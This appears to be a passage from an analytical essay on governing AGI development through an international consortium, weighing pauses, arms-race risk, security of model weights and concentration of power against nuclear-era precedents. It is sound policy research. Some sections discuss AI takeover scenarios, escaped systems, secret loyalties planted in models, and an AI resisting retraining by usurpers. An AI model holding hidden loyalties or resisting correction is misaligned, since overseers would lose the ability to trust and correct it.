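| Several Western companies, no common rule | Month 24 | Month 26 (another Western company) | 2 months |
| Several Western companies that one government can halt | Month 24 | Month 30 (China) | 6 months |
| One joint project | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| One joint project, and China speeds up by six months | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| One joint project, slowed by bureaucracy | Month 28 | Month 30 | 2 months |

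A joint project can pause the longest if it works efficiently and China does not respond. If China speeds up by six months, the project has no more time than the regulated companies, and dangerous AI arrives six months sooner. A slow project is in no better position than a company in an unregulated race, although everyone has four more months to prepare.

A pause also helps only if safety research advances during it. In Gan's model, six months of safety research would cut the danger at every later stage by about 40%. Without any progress, a pause would only mean living longer with dangerous systems that were already running. Three quarters of the danger in the model comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months of the race. This supports MacAskill's view that a month's pause is worth more late than early, though the timing of the danger is another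 of Gan's assumptions.

### Would the project really stop?

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger could make a pause less likely at the crucial time, even if it lengthened the lead, because a government that has spent a trillion dollars to beat China will find it hard to tell voters that the project must stop for six months. Scientists would seldom have proof of danger that could settle the argument, and would more often have a few worrying test results that officials could interpret either way. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a government project might respond to inconclusive tests by accepting some risk of catastrophe, for fear that an adversary would overtake it.

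Officials could choose to build superintelligence even if they take the danger seriously. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes hypothetical American leaders who are about to build it and are 90% sure they can control it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider as bad as losing control. They go ahead because they prefer a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk that China builds it. A longer lead over China should reduce their fear, but only if they trust their intelligence services' estimate of that lead.

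Several governments together might be more willing to stop development than one government alone. Canada or the Netherlands has less at stake in the contest between the United States and China, and could insist on a pause that an American president would rather avoid. But they would also have invested in the project, and if the coalition was formed to beat China, its governments would have promised their voters that they would win.

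The best remedy is probably to set rules for pausing before anyone wants to avoid a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote hers for a purely American project, but most of them would suit an international one. Under them, any technician could stop a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the team would have to give the board evidence that continuing was acceptably safe. A supermajority would also have to approve each stage: starting a run, moving from basic training to refinement, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems.

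Under these rules, a divided board would have to stop, not carry on as it would under an ordinary voting rule. This would be especially important in MacAskill's project, where the United States, with 52% of the votes, could refuse any pause but could not pass a checkpoint alone as long as other governments held enough of the remaining votes. A merger would also make strict limits easier to keep. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A single project would have no domestic competitor to justify doing so.

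### Can a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to win that race assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands it, it would see an American project as a threat to China's survival, and may judge that attacking the data centres is less dangerous than waiting for the project to succeed. An AI able to defeat every army would also be the worst kind of system to lose control of, and it would give whoever commanded it enormous power over their own country.

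The long lead that MacAskill wants for safety is therefore more dangerous than the timeline suggests, because it gives a rival the most reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China could fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The United States could hide its progress, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or China could believe that it still had a good chance of winning, but this would require a close race, with no time for pauses.

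Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They say governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over computer research that seems harmless. But they think the risk would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

If racing is so dangerous, both sides should prefer restraint, provided each trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, and a race between them is worth 1 to each. A country that holds back while the other races gets nothing. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their explanation.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections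 could create that much trust.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were above 10, each would race whatever the other did. Someone who expects superintelligence to be easy to control will choose a high number, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already fear losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

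The argument about war applies to a coalition almost as well as to one country. Katzke and Futerman describe the view they oppose as one in which "a coalition of democracies" builds superintelligence first. To China, nine hostile countries with a common project would look almost as threatening as one. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that were falling behind regularly turned to military action, partly because no treaty protected their independence once someone else had very powerful AI. MacAskill's offers to outsiders could help, since his sovereignty pledge is meant to be that kind of treaty, but China would have to believe that a board with an American majority would keep it.

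A project with both the United States and China as full members would avoid most of the problem, since neither would have to fear the other's success. MAGIC could be such a project. But the two countries would need to trust each other enough to share a technology as important as AGI, and with that much trust they could also agree not to build it.

### Protecting the weights

A rival that stole the model weights could erase a developer's lead in a day. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their best model to a foreign intelligence service. The probability that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project with equally good security would have a 20% chance. Even if it attracted more capable attackers because it was a more valuable target, and this doubled the chance to 40%, it would still be safer. Assuming independence somewhat overstates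 the single project's advantage, because a spy who finds a flaw in one company's defences may find the same flaw in the others'.

A single project would have more money for security and probably more help from intelligence agencies. Hadshar and Davidson accept that its model weights would be harder to steal, but they expect attacks to be more serious and to start earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also be so large that it had more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies did. They see no reason in principle why the American government could not secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. They conclude that a single project would do more to protect the weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

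An international project would also give spies more people to bribe, blackmail or persuade, because its employees would come from nine countries in MacAskill's plan and from every country in MAGIC's. Forethought lists this as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project. Four of MacAskill's nine founding countries are also outside the Five Eyes alliance. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founding countries would protect stored copies, but it would do less to protect a model in use, because the project would have to decrypt the weights somewhere to run it.

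Very strict security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman point out that isolated computers and constant surveillance could discourage the best researchers from joining, and that putting everything in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack, which is a particular problem for MAGIC's isolated facility. They add that if rivals can steal the weights, the project loses its lead, but if rivals can't, they have more reason to attack. MacAskill hopes to give outsiders enough benefits that they would neither steal the weights nor attack.

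### One organisation's mistakes

MacAskill lists bureaucracy among his main hesitations about an international project. He thinks it could make the project fall behind its competitors, or make it incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. Several governments would have to agree on contracts, sites and staff, and ITER's delays suggest that this could be slow. Slowness can help safety by giving researchers everywhere more time, but it can also delay security improvements or a decision to pause training.

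A single project could also **commit itself to the wrong research**. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so it helps to have people trying different ones. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach its own team, and merge teams only if one direction proved especially promising. That would preserve some variety, but all the teams would depend on the same managers for money and computing power. She also expects such an organisation to favour people who consider the risks small, unless it has strong protections for dissent. An employee who loses an argument about the risks at OpenAI today can move to Anthropic or start a company, but a ban on outside frontier work would remove both options.

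Having more projects also increases the chance that at least one loses control of its AI. If each of three projects had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same skill. This is a good reason to merge if one escaped system would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason if the other projects' AI systems could help people detect and contain the escaped one. After a merger, there might be no independent system of similar strength to help, and a hidden flaw in the project's model could affect every country that used it.

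Governments could reduce both dangers without a merger by sharing what their researchers learn about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so the same reasoning applies to alignment research. But some of this research also makes models more capable or more useful, and a government that believes it is in a race will hesitate to share it.

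## Would a consortium spread authority or concentrate it?

A consortium would spread authority if it replaced one government's AGI project, because several governments would have to agree on decisions that one could otherwise make alone. It would concentrate authority if it replaced several regulated companies, because one organisation would hold the authority now divided among them. In his comparison for Forethought, MacAskill counts a lower risk of dictatorship as an advantage of his plan over a purely American project, and the abuse of centralised power as a disadvantage compared with regulated private companies.

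Several companies build frontier AI today, so a consortium founded now would at first concentrate power. It would leave power more widely spread only if the American government would otherwise take over the work itself, or if one company were about to get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it.

### How a laboratory could become a world government

In the Forethought paper *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar explain how the first AGI project could end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. The project's governing board would probably make the final decisions about how the AGI behaves. If the developers can align the AGI, the board controls both it and the more capable systems it helps to build.

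An intelligence explosion would put the project's AI systems far ahead of everyone else's. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. It could also claim the resources of space and keep others away from them. Other governments would have only the powers the project's board chose to leave them. The board might give power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

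This would take an unusual kind of intelligence explosion. Progress would have to be fast enough that rivals could not catch up. It would also have to last long enough to turn a software lead into military and economic dominance, and happen mostly inside the project. If the project still needed new chips from Taiwan and spare parts from the Netherlands, its suppliers could demand a share of control before it became dominant. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion of this kind. That is enough reason to prepare for one, but not enough to determine how much governments should sacrifice in the likelier cases where competitors keep up.

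A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government is stronger and can monitor or seize it. A government's project has no stronger authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment until they got access to the weights. A consortium would weaken that check, since it could include every important chip supplier and many of the countries that might otherwise have made the threats. Its members would protect each other from a dictator inside the project, but their participation would also make the project harder for outsiders to resist.

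MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless conclude that, given the danger, the project should be public, multinational, democratic and temporary. They want it to be public because company boards have never had to restrain political power. A chief executive whose AGI obeyed him could outwit his directors or ignore them. They want several governments involved so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian, and they want those governments to be democracies because democratic leaders seldom want to rule as autocrats. They would make the terms temporary because people will understand the problem better later, with AGI to advise them.

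They hold these views weakly and claim only that the world-government scenario makes such features more attractive. A footnote in the LessWrong copy of the Forethought note concedes that putting governments in charge could itself concentrate power, because governments face fewer checks than companies.

### How much protection do extra governments add?

Another footnote in Forethought's LessWrong copy gives a simple model. Suppose the leader of a democracy has, at any one time, a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders have to cooperate to do it, the chance that they all want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four.

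The voting rules determine *n*. Under MacAskill's plan the United States can win ordinary votes alone, so *n* is 1 for those decisions and the other members add no protection. Major decisions are safer if the treaty requires six of the nine founders to agree, because an American president would then need five of the eight allies. The chance that the president and at least five allies would all agree is about 0.2%, which is very low. The formula gives an even lower figure, 0.2⁶ or about 0.006%, because it assumes six particular leaders, when any five allies would do.

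However, the calculation assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently of each other, when a war or an economic crisis can push many countries in the same direction. Suppose that there is such a crisis 10% of the time and that it raises each leader's chance to 60%, while in calmer times the chance is about 16%, which keeps the average at 20%. The chance that the president and at least five allies would all favour autocracy then rises to 3.6%. That is still much lower than 20%, but about 17 times as high as in the model without crises.

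Would-be autocrats would also have trouble agreeing on which of them should rule, so the coalition is safer than these figures imply. However, the model does not account for a leader who ignores the vote, as someone who controls the computers, the staff and the territory around them may be able to do.

### One ruler, a hundred million people or eight billion

*AGI and World Government* treats each tenfold increase in the number of people represented as an equal gain, so on its view replacing one ruler with a democratic coalition matters far more than extending representation from the coalition to everyone. According to the footnotes, a wide range of moral views makes it more likely that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful, and it allows compromises between them.

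On that reasoning, adding more people matters little once the population is already large. A view held by one person in a million would have about a hundred supporters among a hundred million people chosen at random. But the citizens of the nine founding countries are not a random sample of the world's population, since none of those countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Replacing some of the founders with very different democracies, such as India or Brazil, would increase diversity more than adding another hundred million people from countries like the current founders.

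Comparing the consortium with a single ruler also overstates its advantage. A purely American project that remained under democratic control would represent about 340 million people, while the nine founders together have roughly 760 million. By MacAskill and Hadshar's measure, that is a gain of about a third of an order of magnitude. Nearly all the benefit of including the other eight countries must therefore come from making a dictatorship less likely, which depends on whether they could stop one. Their populations are little help in judging that, because nine governments and their officials would make the decisions.

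The argument also doesn't address consent. Even if a board of nine democracies made the same decisions that a world assembly would have made, everyone else would still be under the board's power without having agreed to it.

### What would disappear with the competitors

In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson identify several ways that merging the Western projects would concentrate power. The merged project would have more chips, money and staff than any one company has now. It would also lose the rivals best able to notice that a model favours its makers.

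The public would probably get less access to advanced AI under a consortium. Competing companies sell their best systems early and cheaply because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A consortium with a monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself. By the time AGI arrives, this could affect how well newspapers investigate and opposition parties plan, and whether small countries can defend their computers.

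A single project would also have closer ties to the US government. The government will work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president and a limited number of senior officials could get to know one developer better than they could each of five. Closer ties would give the project access to the state's other resources, and would make the project and the government less able to restrain each other. An international board would help, since British or Japanese officials do not work for the American president, but it would help less if American officials made the day-to-day decisions.

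These changes matter most if someone tries to seize power, a danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers, police officers and civil servants to obey them, and many coups have failed because too few did. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove that need. Developers could openly make the systems loyal to the head of an institution. A few insiders could give them a secret loyalty that tests do not reveal, and the systems might pass it on to their successors. Or a small group could keep the most useful abilities, such as military planning and hacking, for itself.

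A consortium would make it harder to build an AI openly loyal to one president, because other governments would see the model specification. Secret loyalty could become more dangerous, because every member would depend on the same model and few experts outside the project would be able to examine a model that capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also advise governments to buy military AI from more than one developer, which would be impossible if only one developer were allowed to exist.

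Hadshar and Davidson suggest a design that would keep some competition. The central project would do only the basic training and safety tests, and would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would widen access and bring outside experts back. But companies now share their products because they would lose customers if they stopped. The central project would share because of a rule, which is easier to change. The companies would also find it hard to notice a secret loyalty if every product they sold came from the same original model.

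### Why Forethought's researchers disagree

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence, whereas Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger. Hadshar co-wrote both *AGI and World Government* and the note against a merger, but the two are consistent. *AGI and World Government* covers which features would be desirable if one project might come to rule the world, while the note covers whether to have one project at all.

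They also differ on what would happen without a consortium. MacAskill and Hadshar think that if a private company seemed about to build AGI first, its government would step in, probably in haste and without foreign partners. A planned consortium would then replace a hurried national project. Hadshar and Davidson think several companies could survive. Training costs may reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Competition law discourages monopolies, and governments can get much of what they need through contracts, as they do from arms manufacturers.

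Hadshar and Davidson also worry about a decisive strategic advantage, but they think governments could prevent one by limiting how far ahead the leader can get. One rule would require the leader to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best model. If effective compute grew 24-fold a year, fourfold from larger runs and sixfold from better algorithms, the rule would limit the lead to about nine months. During an intelligence explosion, a tenfold gain might take only weeks, so the permitted lead would shrink automatically. However, every sale would give another organisation dangerous weights to protect.

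MacAskill values a monopoly more than Hadshar and Davidson do because it would allow pauses. They know of no plan robust enough to stop a central project from ignoring its own rules once it had become very powerful. MacAskill has the better case if the US government is going to nationalise AGI anyway, but theirs is better if it is willing to regulate several companies and leave them independent. Hadshar and Davidson add that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the choice between them.

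### How the United States shut out Britain

Britain and the United States worked together to build a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, but the United States, which hosted the project, excluded Britain soon after it succeeded. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had signed the secret Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of US-UK Agreement about Development of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) includes the text, which gave Britain strong formal rights. Each country agreed never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

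Other terms were weaker. Researchers working on the same part of the science would share everything, but sharing information about large plants would depend on special arrangements. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with its own plutonium reactors. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more. Attlee objected that Britain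 had given up atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to the information.

The U.S. Congress wrote the exclusion into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act. It banned the export of fissionable material and barred the sharing of industrial information until "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use existed. The Act also called for an atomic programme consistent with America's international arrangements, but according to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947.

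Britain had uranium ore that the Americans wanted, however. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain's share piled up unused while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947. Under the arrangement of January 1948, it received most of the ore and resumed sharing information with Britain in nine areas, though Arneson acknowledges that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to veto the use of the bomb.

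Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. An excluded member of an AGI consortium would find it much harder to recover this way, because it would have agreed not to run a frontier programme of its own. Even a one-year exclusion could be permanent if an intelligence explosion took place during that year.

A public treaty would avoid one of Britain's mistakes, since Congress could not later say it had not known about the promise. Congress could still override the treaty, because American courts follow a later Act of Congress when the two conflict. Allies would also need to define cooperation precisely, for example by listing the weights, training methods and engineering records that each may copy. The uranium talks suggest that a partner keeps more influence while the host still needs deliveries from it than after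 it has handed over everything it had to offer.

### Would the checks survive success?

MacAskill anticipates this danger, and his shut-off switches and divided weights are meant to guard against it.

The leaders of every founding country would have access to the kill switches, but the plan does not say whether one leader could shut everything down or several would have to agree. If one leader could act alone, the others could not outvote a worried ally, but a mistake, a threat or a hacked telephone in any of nine capitals could stop the project. If each of the nine switches had a 1% chance a year of being triggered wrongly, the chance of at least one going off wrongly in a year would be 8.6%. If three founders had to act together, the chance of three independent errors in a year would be below 0.01%, and the United States still could not prevent its allies from using the switches.

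The switches matter mainly for the half of the computers on American soil, since the other host governments could cut the power to the computers they host. A switch that sends a signal to stop is weak, because whoever controls the building can disconnect it. Chips that stop working unless the founders renew their permission every few days would be safer. American engineers might eventually remove this protection too, especially with AGI to help them, or move the model to ordinary commercial data centres. A switch would give the allies some time to respond, but they would need to decide beforehand how to use that time.

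The allies might also hesitate to shut the project down, because the more successful it became, the more a shutdown would harm their own countries. In the first year, a shutdown would interrupt research. Ten years later, the project's systems could be running hospitals, power grids and tax offices in every member country.

Splitting control of the encrypted weights relies on better-understood technology. In one standard method, called secret sharing, the key that unlocks the weights is a point on a mathematical curve, and each founder holds a different point on the same curve. The curve can be chosen so that any six founders can combine their points to recover the key but five learn nothing about it, so no single country could open a stored copy alone.

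Once six founders had agreed to start the system, however, whoever controlled the machines might copy the weights from memory, unless the hardware kept the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor. The split would protect a new model that the project had finished but not yet switched on, but it would do little to protect the allies if the United States seized a model that was already running and used it to train the next one.

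A **model specification** that bars loyalty to any one state or person could still work if both of these checks failed. Even if soldiers took over the building, an AGI trained not to help anyone seize power would still refuse. The founders would need to know, however, that the training had succeeded and that no one had added a secret loyalty. Each could send its own experts to inspect the training data, retrain copies and search for hidden behaviour, but no known test could confirm either point conclusively.

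The specification would also have to apply to the board. An AI that is loyal to no country but obeys a majority of the board would in effect obey the United States on ordinary matters. The AI could be made to refuse some of the board's orders, but safety researchers want people to be able to correct or retrain a faulty model, and whoever seized the project could use that power to remove the refusal. To resist retraining by usurpers, the AI would have to judge for itself who the usurpers were, and a mistaken AI could then resist its rightful owners. Requiring six founders to approve any change to this part of the specification is a reasonable compromise, but it again depends on controlling the computers.

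Together, these protections would make a sudden seizure slower, more visible and less certain to succeed, which might deter a president who was only tempted. They would do much less to stop one who had prepared for years and had the support of the project's American staff.

### Who could authorise the founders?

If the founders' parliaments ratified the treaty, the project would have a better mandate than any company has. But those parliaments represent only their own citizens, less than a tenth of humanity. Selling shares to other governments or promising them benefits would not give the founders authority over people whose governments had refused.

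A vote in the UN General Assembly would help because every state has a vote there, though many of those states do not let their people choose their leaders. The founders could also ask for less authority. Countries already license dangerous laboratories without asking the whole world, and a treaty could authorise the project to build and test AGI while barring it from making decisions that would bind everyone, such as who owns resources in space, what rights digital minds have, and whether one institution should have a permanent monopoly of force. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where it can, but his draft treaty does not prohibit the board from making such decisions.

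Alongside the sovereignty pledge, his draft contains a promise not to use AI "to persecute people on its own soil". This promise would protect the founders' citizens too, and it may matter more than the sovereignty pledge if a member turns authoritarian. Under the draft, the same board would enforce it.

### Would the interim terms end?

MacAskill's deadline for replacing the first agreement is five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest. This follows the example of Intelsat, whose members renegotiated theirs three years late and ended the American majority. The United Nations is a less encouraging example. Its Charter, which took effect in 1945, gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. It also required the General Assembly to consider, ten years later, holding a conference to review the Charter. The Assembly agreed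 in 1955 to hold one at an appropriate time, but still has not. Any amendment needs the consent of all five permanent members, and none of them has given up its veto.

Intelsat's members had to write a new agreement, while the UN only had to consider holding a conference. The United States also gave up less at Intelsat, where it lost its majority in a telephone business but kept its armed forces, its rockets and its own satellites. A state asked to give up control of AGI would lose much more, and it could block amendments as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

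The timing is also awkward, because MacAskill's definition of AGI includes physical work. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI had met that definition, and the five years would begin only then. A system could surpass every scientist and military general well before it could do a plumber's job more cheaply than a human, so an intelligence explosion could finish before the interim terms ended.

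A safer treaty would start the countdown to shared control earlier, for instance when AI could do most of the project's own research, and would let the board's powers lapse unless a wider group of countries renewed them. This would still be hard to enforce once members relied on the AI systems, since few governments would switch them off over a missed negotiating deadline. The founders' promise to share control is most credible if they begin doing so before AGI arrives.

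### Several laboratories, or shares for anyone

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes a network that would avoid putting one organisation in charge. Democracies would fund several non-profit laboratories in different countries, each independent of its government. They would aim to build safe AI that could defend humanity against rogue systems, and their rules would forbid using it for military or economic dominance. An international organisation above them would coordinate the work, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. The laboratories would keep their discoveries secret from the public but share them with each other.

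If one host country became a dictatorship, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the other laboratories would have systems of comparable strength. A single project cannot offer this safeguard, however it arranges its votes or switches. Competition between the laboratories would also encourage different approaches. Bengio wants to link the network to an institution such as the United Nations so that rich countries do not take all the power at the expense of poorer ones. Bengio (2025) raises the concern again in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, which lists the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk.

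The balance between the laboratories depends on their honesty. A laboratory that stopped reporting its best results could gain a lead before the others noticed, and during an intelligence explosion a few weeks might be enough. The network would also have more sites to guard than a single project, and it would have to catch up with companies that spend far more on AI research than governments now do. Forcing those companies to stop would give the organisation overseeing the laboratories much of the power that Bengio wants to avoid.

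In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments everywhere could buy. He calls this "basically the status quo", with improvements, and does not put it forward with great conviction. The host government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Spreading data centres across several countries would make a seizure harder. Rich and powerful shareholders around the world would have a personal reason to defend the company's property, and rival states could buy influence instead of fighting for it.

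Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has an equal share, to 1, if one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of humanity shares control equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, or about 0.96 for a US project. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

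He does not make this calculation for a consortium. If all the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries shared control equally, the coefficient would be about 0.91, the same as for Bostrom's model. With the votes the founders would hold before anyone else bought in, it would be about 0.94. On this measure, a consortium would not clearly spread control more widely than a stock market. However, its power would come from elections rather than wealth, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of all wealth.

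Share classes could make Bostrom's model much less equal. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the company's shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom prefers to distribute votes widely, but the people who already control AI companies would have to agree.

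| | Intelsat for AGI | Bengio's network | Bostrom's open investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops advanced AI | Contractors working for one organisation | Several non-profit laboratories | One or more companies |
| Who has a say | Governments, in proportion to investment | Democracies, through a joint organisation with links to a global body | Shareholders, within the host government's laws |
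| Who has least influence | Countries outside the project | Countries without a laboratory | People and countries too poor to invest |
| If a host government seizes its site | The other founders have switches and parts of the encrypted weights | The other laboratories have comparable AI | Investors can go to court, and other governments may hold some data centres |

Bostrom's plan is also vulnerable to the kind of legislation that shut out Britain. Congress could repeal its promises to foreign shareholders as easily as it made them, and would be most tempted to do so when the company became decisive for national security. Bostrom accepts that very fast progress might require officials to work inside the company, which would tie it closely to one government after all.

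A consortium could adopt the most useful part of Bengio's plan under a common treaty by keeping at least one full laboratory outside the United States. That laboratory would have its own staff, enough chips to both train and run the latest model, and a right to receive every new version at the same time as the American site. The US government would find this harder to accept than a shut-off switch, because its allies could continue without the United States.

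## Could governments set one up in time?

A few allied governments led by the United States could probably agree on a joint project in about two years, which is how long Intelsat took. That may be too slow, because some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. A project that included China would take longer. The nearest precedent for such a project, a 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, failed.

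### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. The committee passed the job to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a public power company, and another member, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. At first they expected only to list the options, but after about seven weeks of nearly full-time work they agreed on a single plan. They set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

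An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control all the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would close their own dangerous facilities but could still run power stations on fuel from the Authority. The consultants did not think inspectors could prevent cheating if countries ran rival programmes. Under their plan, only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so anyone else doing it would be breaking the rules, whatever explanation they gave. The Authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a violation.

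Like the Authority, MAGIC would be both a monopoly and a laboratory. The Authority would have spread its plants around the world so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill's proposal would divide the data centres among the founding countries for a similar reason.

The United States would give up its secrets in stages, ending with knowledge of the bomb itself. Acheson's committee estimated that telling other governments enough to discuss the plan might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The United States could keep making bombs at first, and the report left open when it would have to stop.

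President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also proposed swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium.

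Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and would consider how to check compliance only after that. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

### Why it failed

The Soviet Union had reasonable objections to Baruch's terms. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, pointed out that its only bargaining advantages were that the Americans knew little about its atomic research or its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. The United States could then have abandoned the deal and kept both the information and its bombs. The veto mattered to Moscow because most UN members sided with the United States, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains.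 Baruch made abolishing the veto his main demand, although doing so would have achieved little. Critics such as Acheson and Wallace saw that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council agreed.

Fairer terms might not have been enough. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspections within the Security Council system in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Many of its officials believed their monopoly would last for years.

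The Commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, since the Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. An AGI treaty would face the same problem, because inspectors who can rule out a secret training run will also learn much about a country's data centres. Zaidi and Dafoe think that AI is harder to verify than nuclear programmes and that its dangers are harder to picture, but they consider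 today's great powers less directly opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union were.

The failure is a particular warning for MacAskill's plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Intelsat for AGI would ask China to stop unapproved frontier training at once, while the United States kept a majority of the votes for years. China's government could call that offer a device for preserving an American monopoly, much as Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, described Baruch's.

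Lilienthal's consultants also relied on being able to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Other scientists soon pointed out that this was impractical. Forethought's proposal to allow helpful AI while banning AI that automates AI research similarly depends on separating safe uses from dangerous ones, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

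Governments did create a nuclear agency, the IAEA, but only in 1957, 11 years after Baruch's speech. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls it a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946, since it mainly oversees nuclear work that countries do themselves.

### How Intelsat did it in two years

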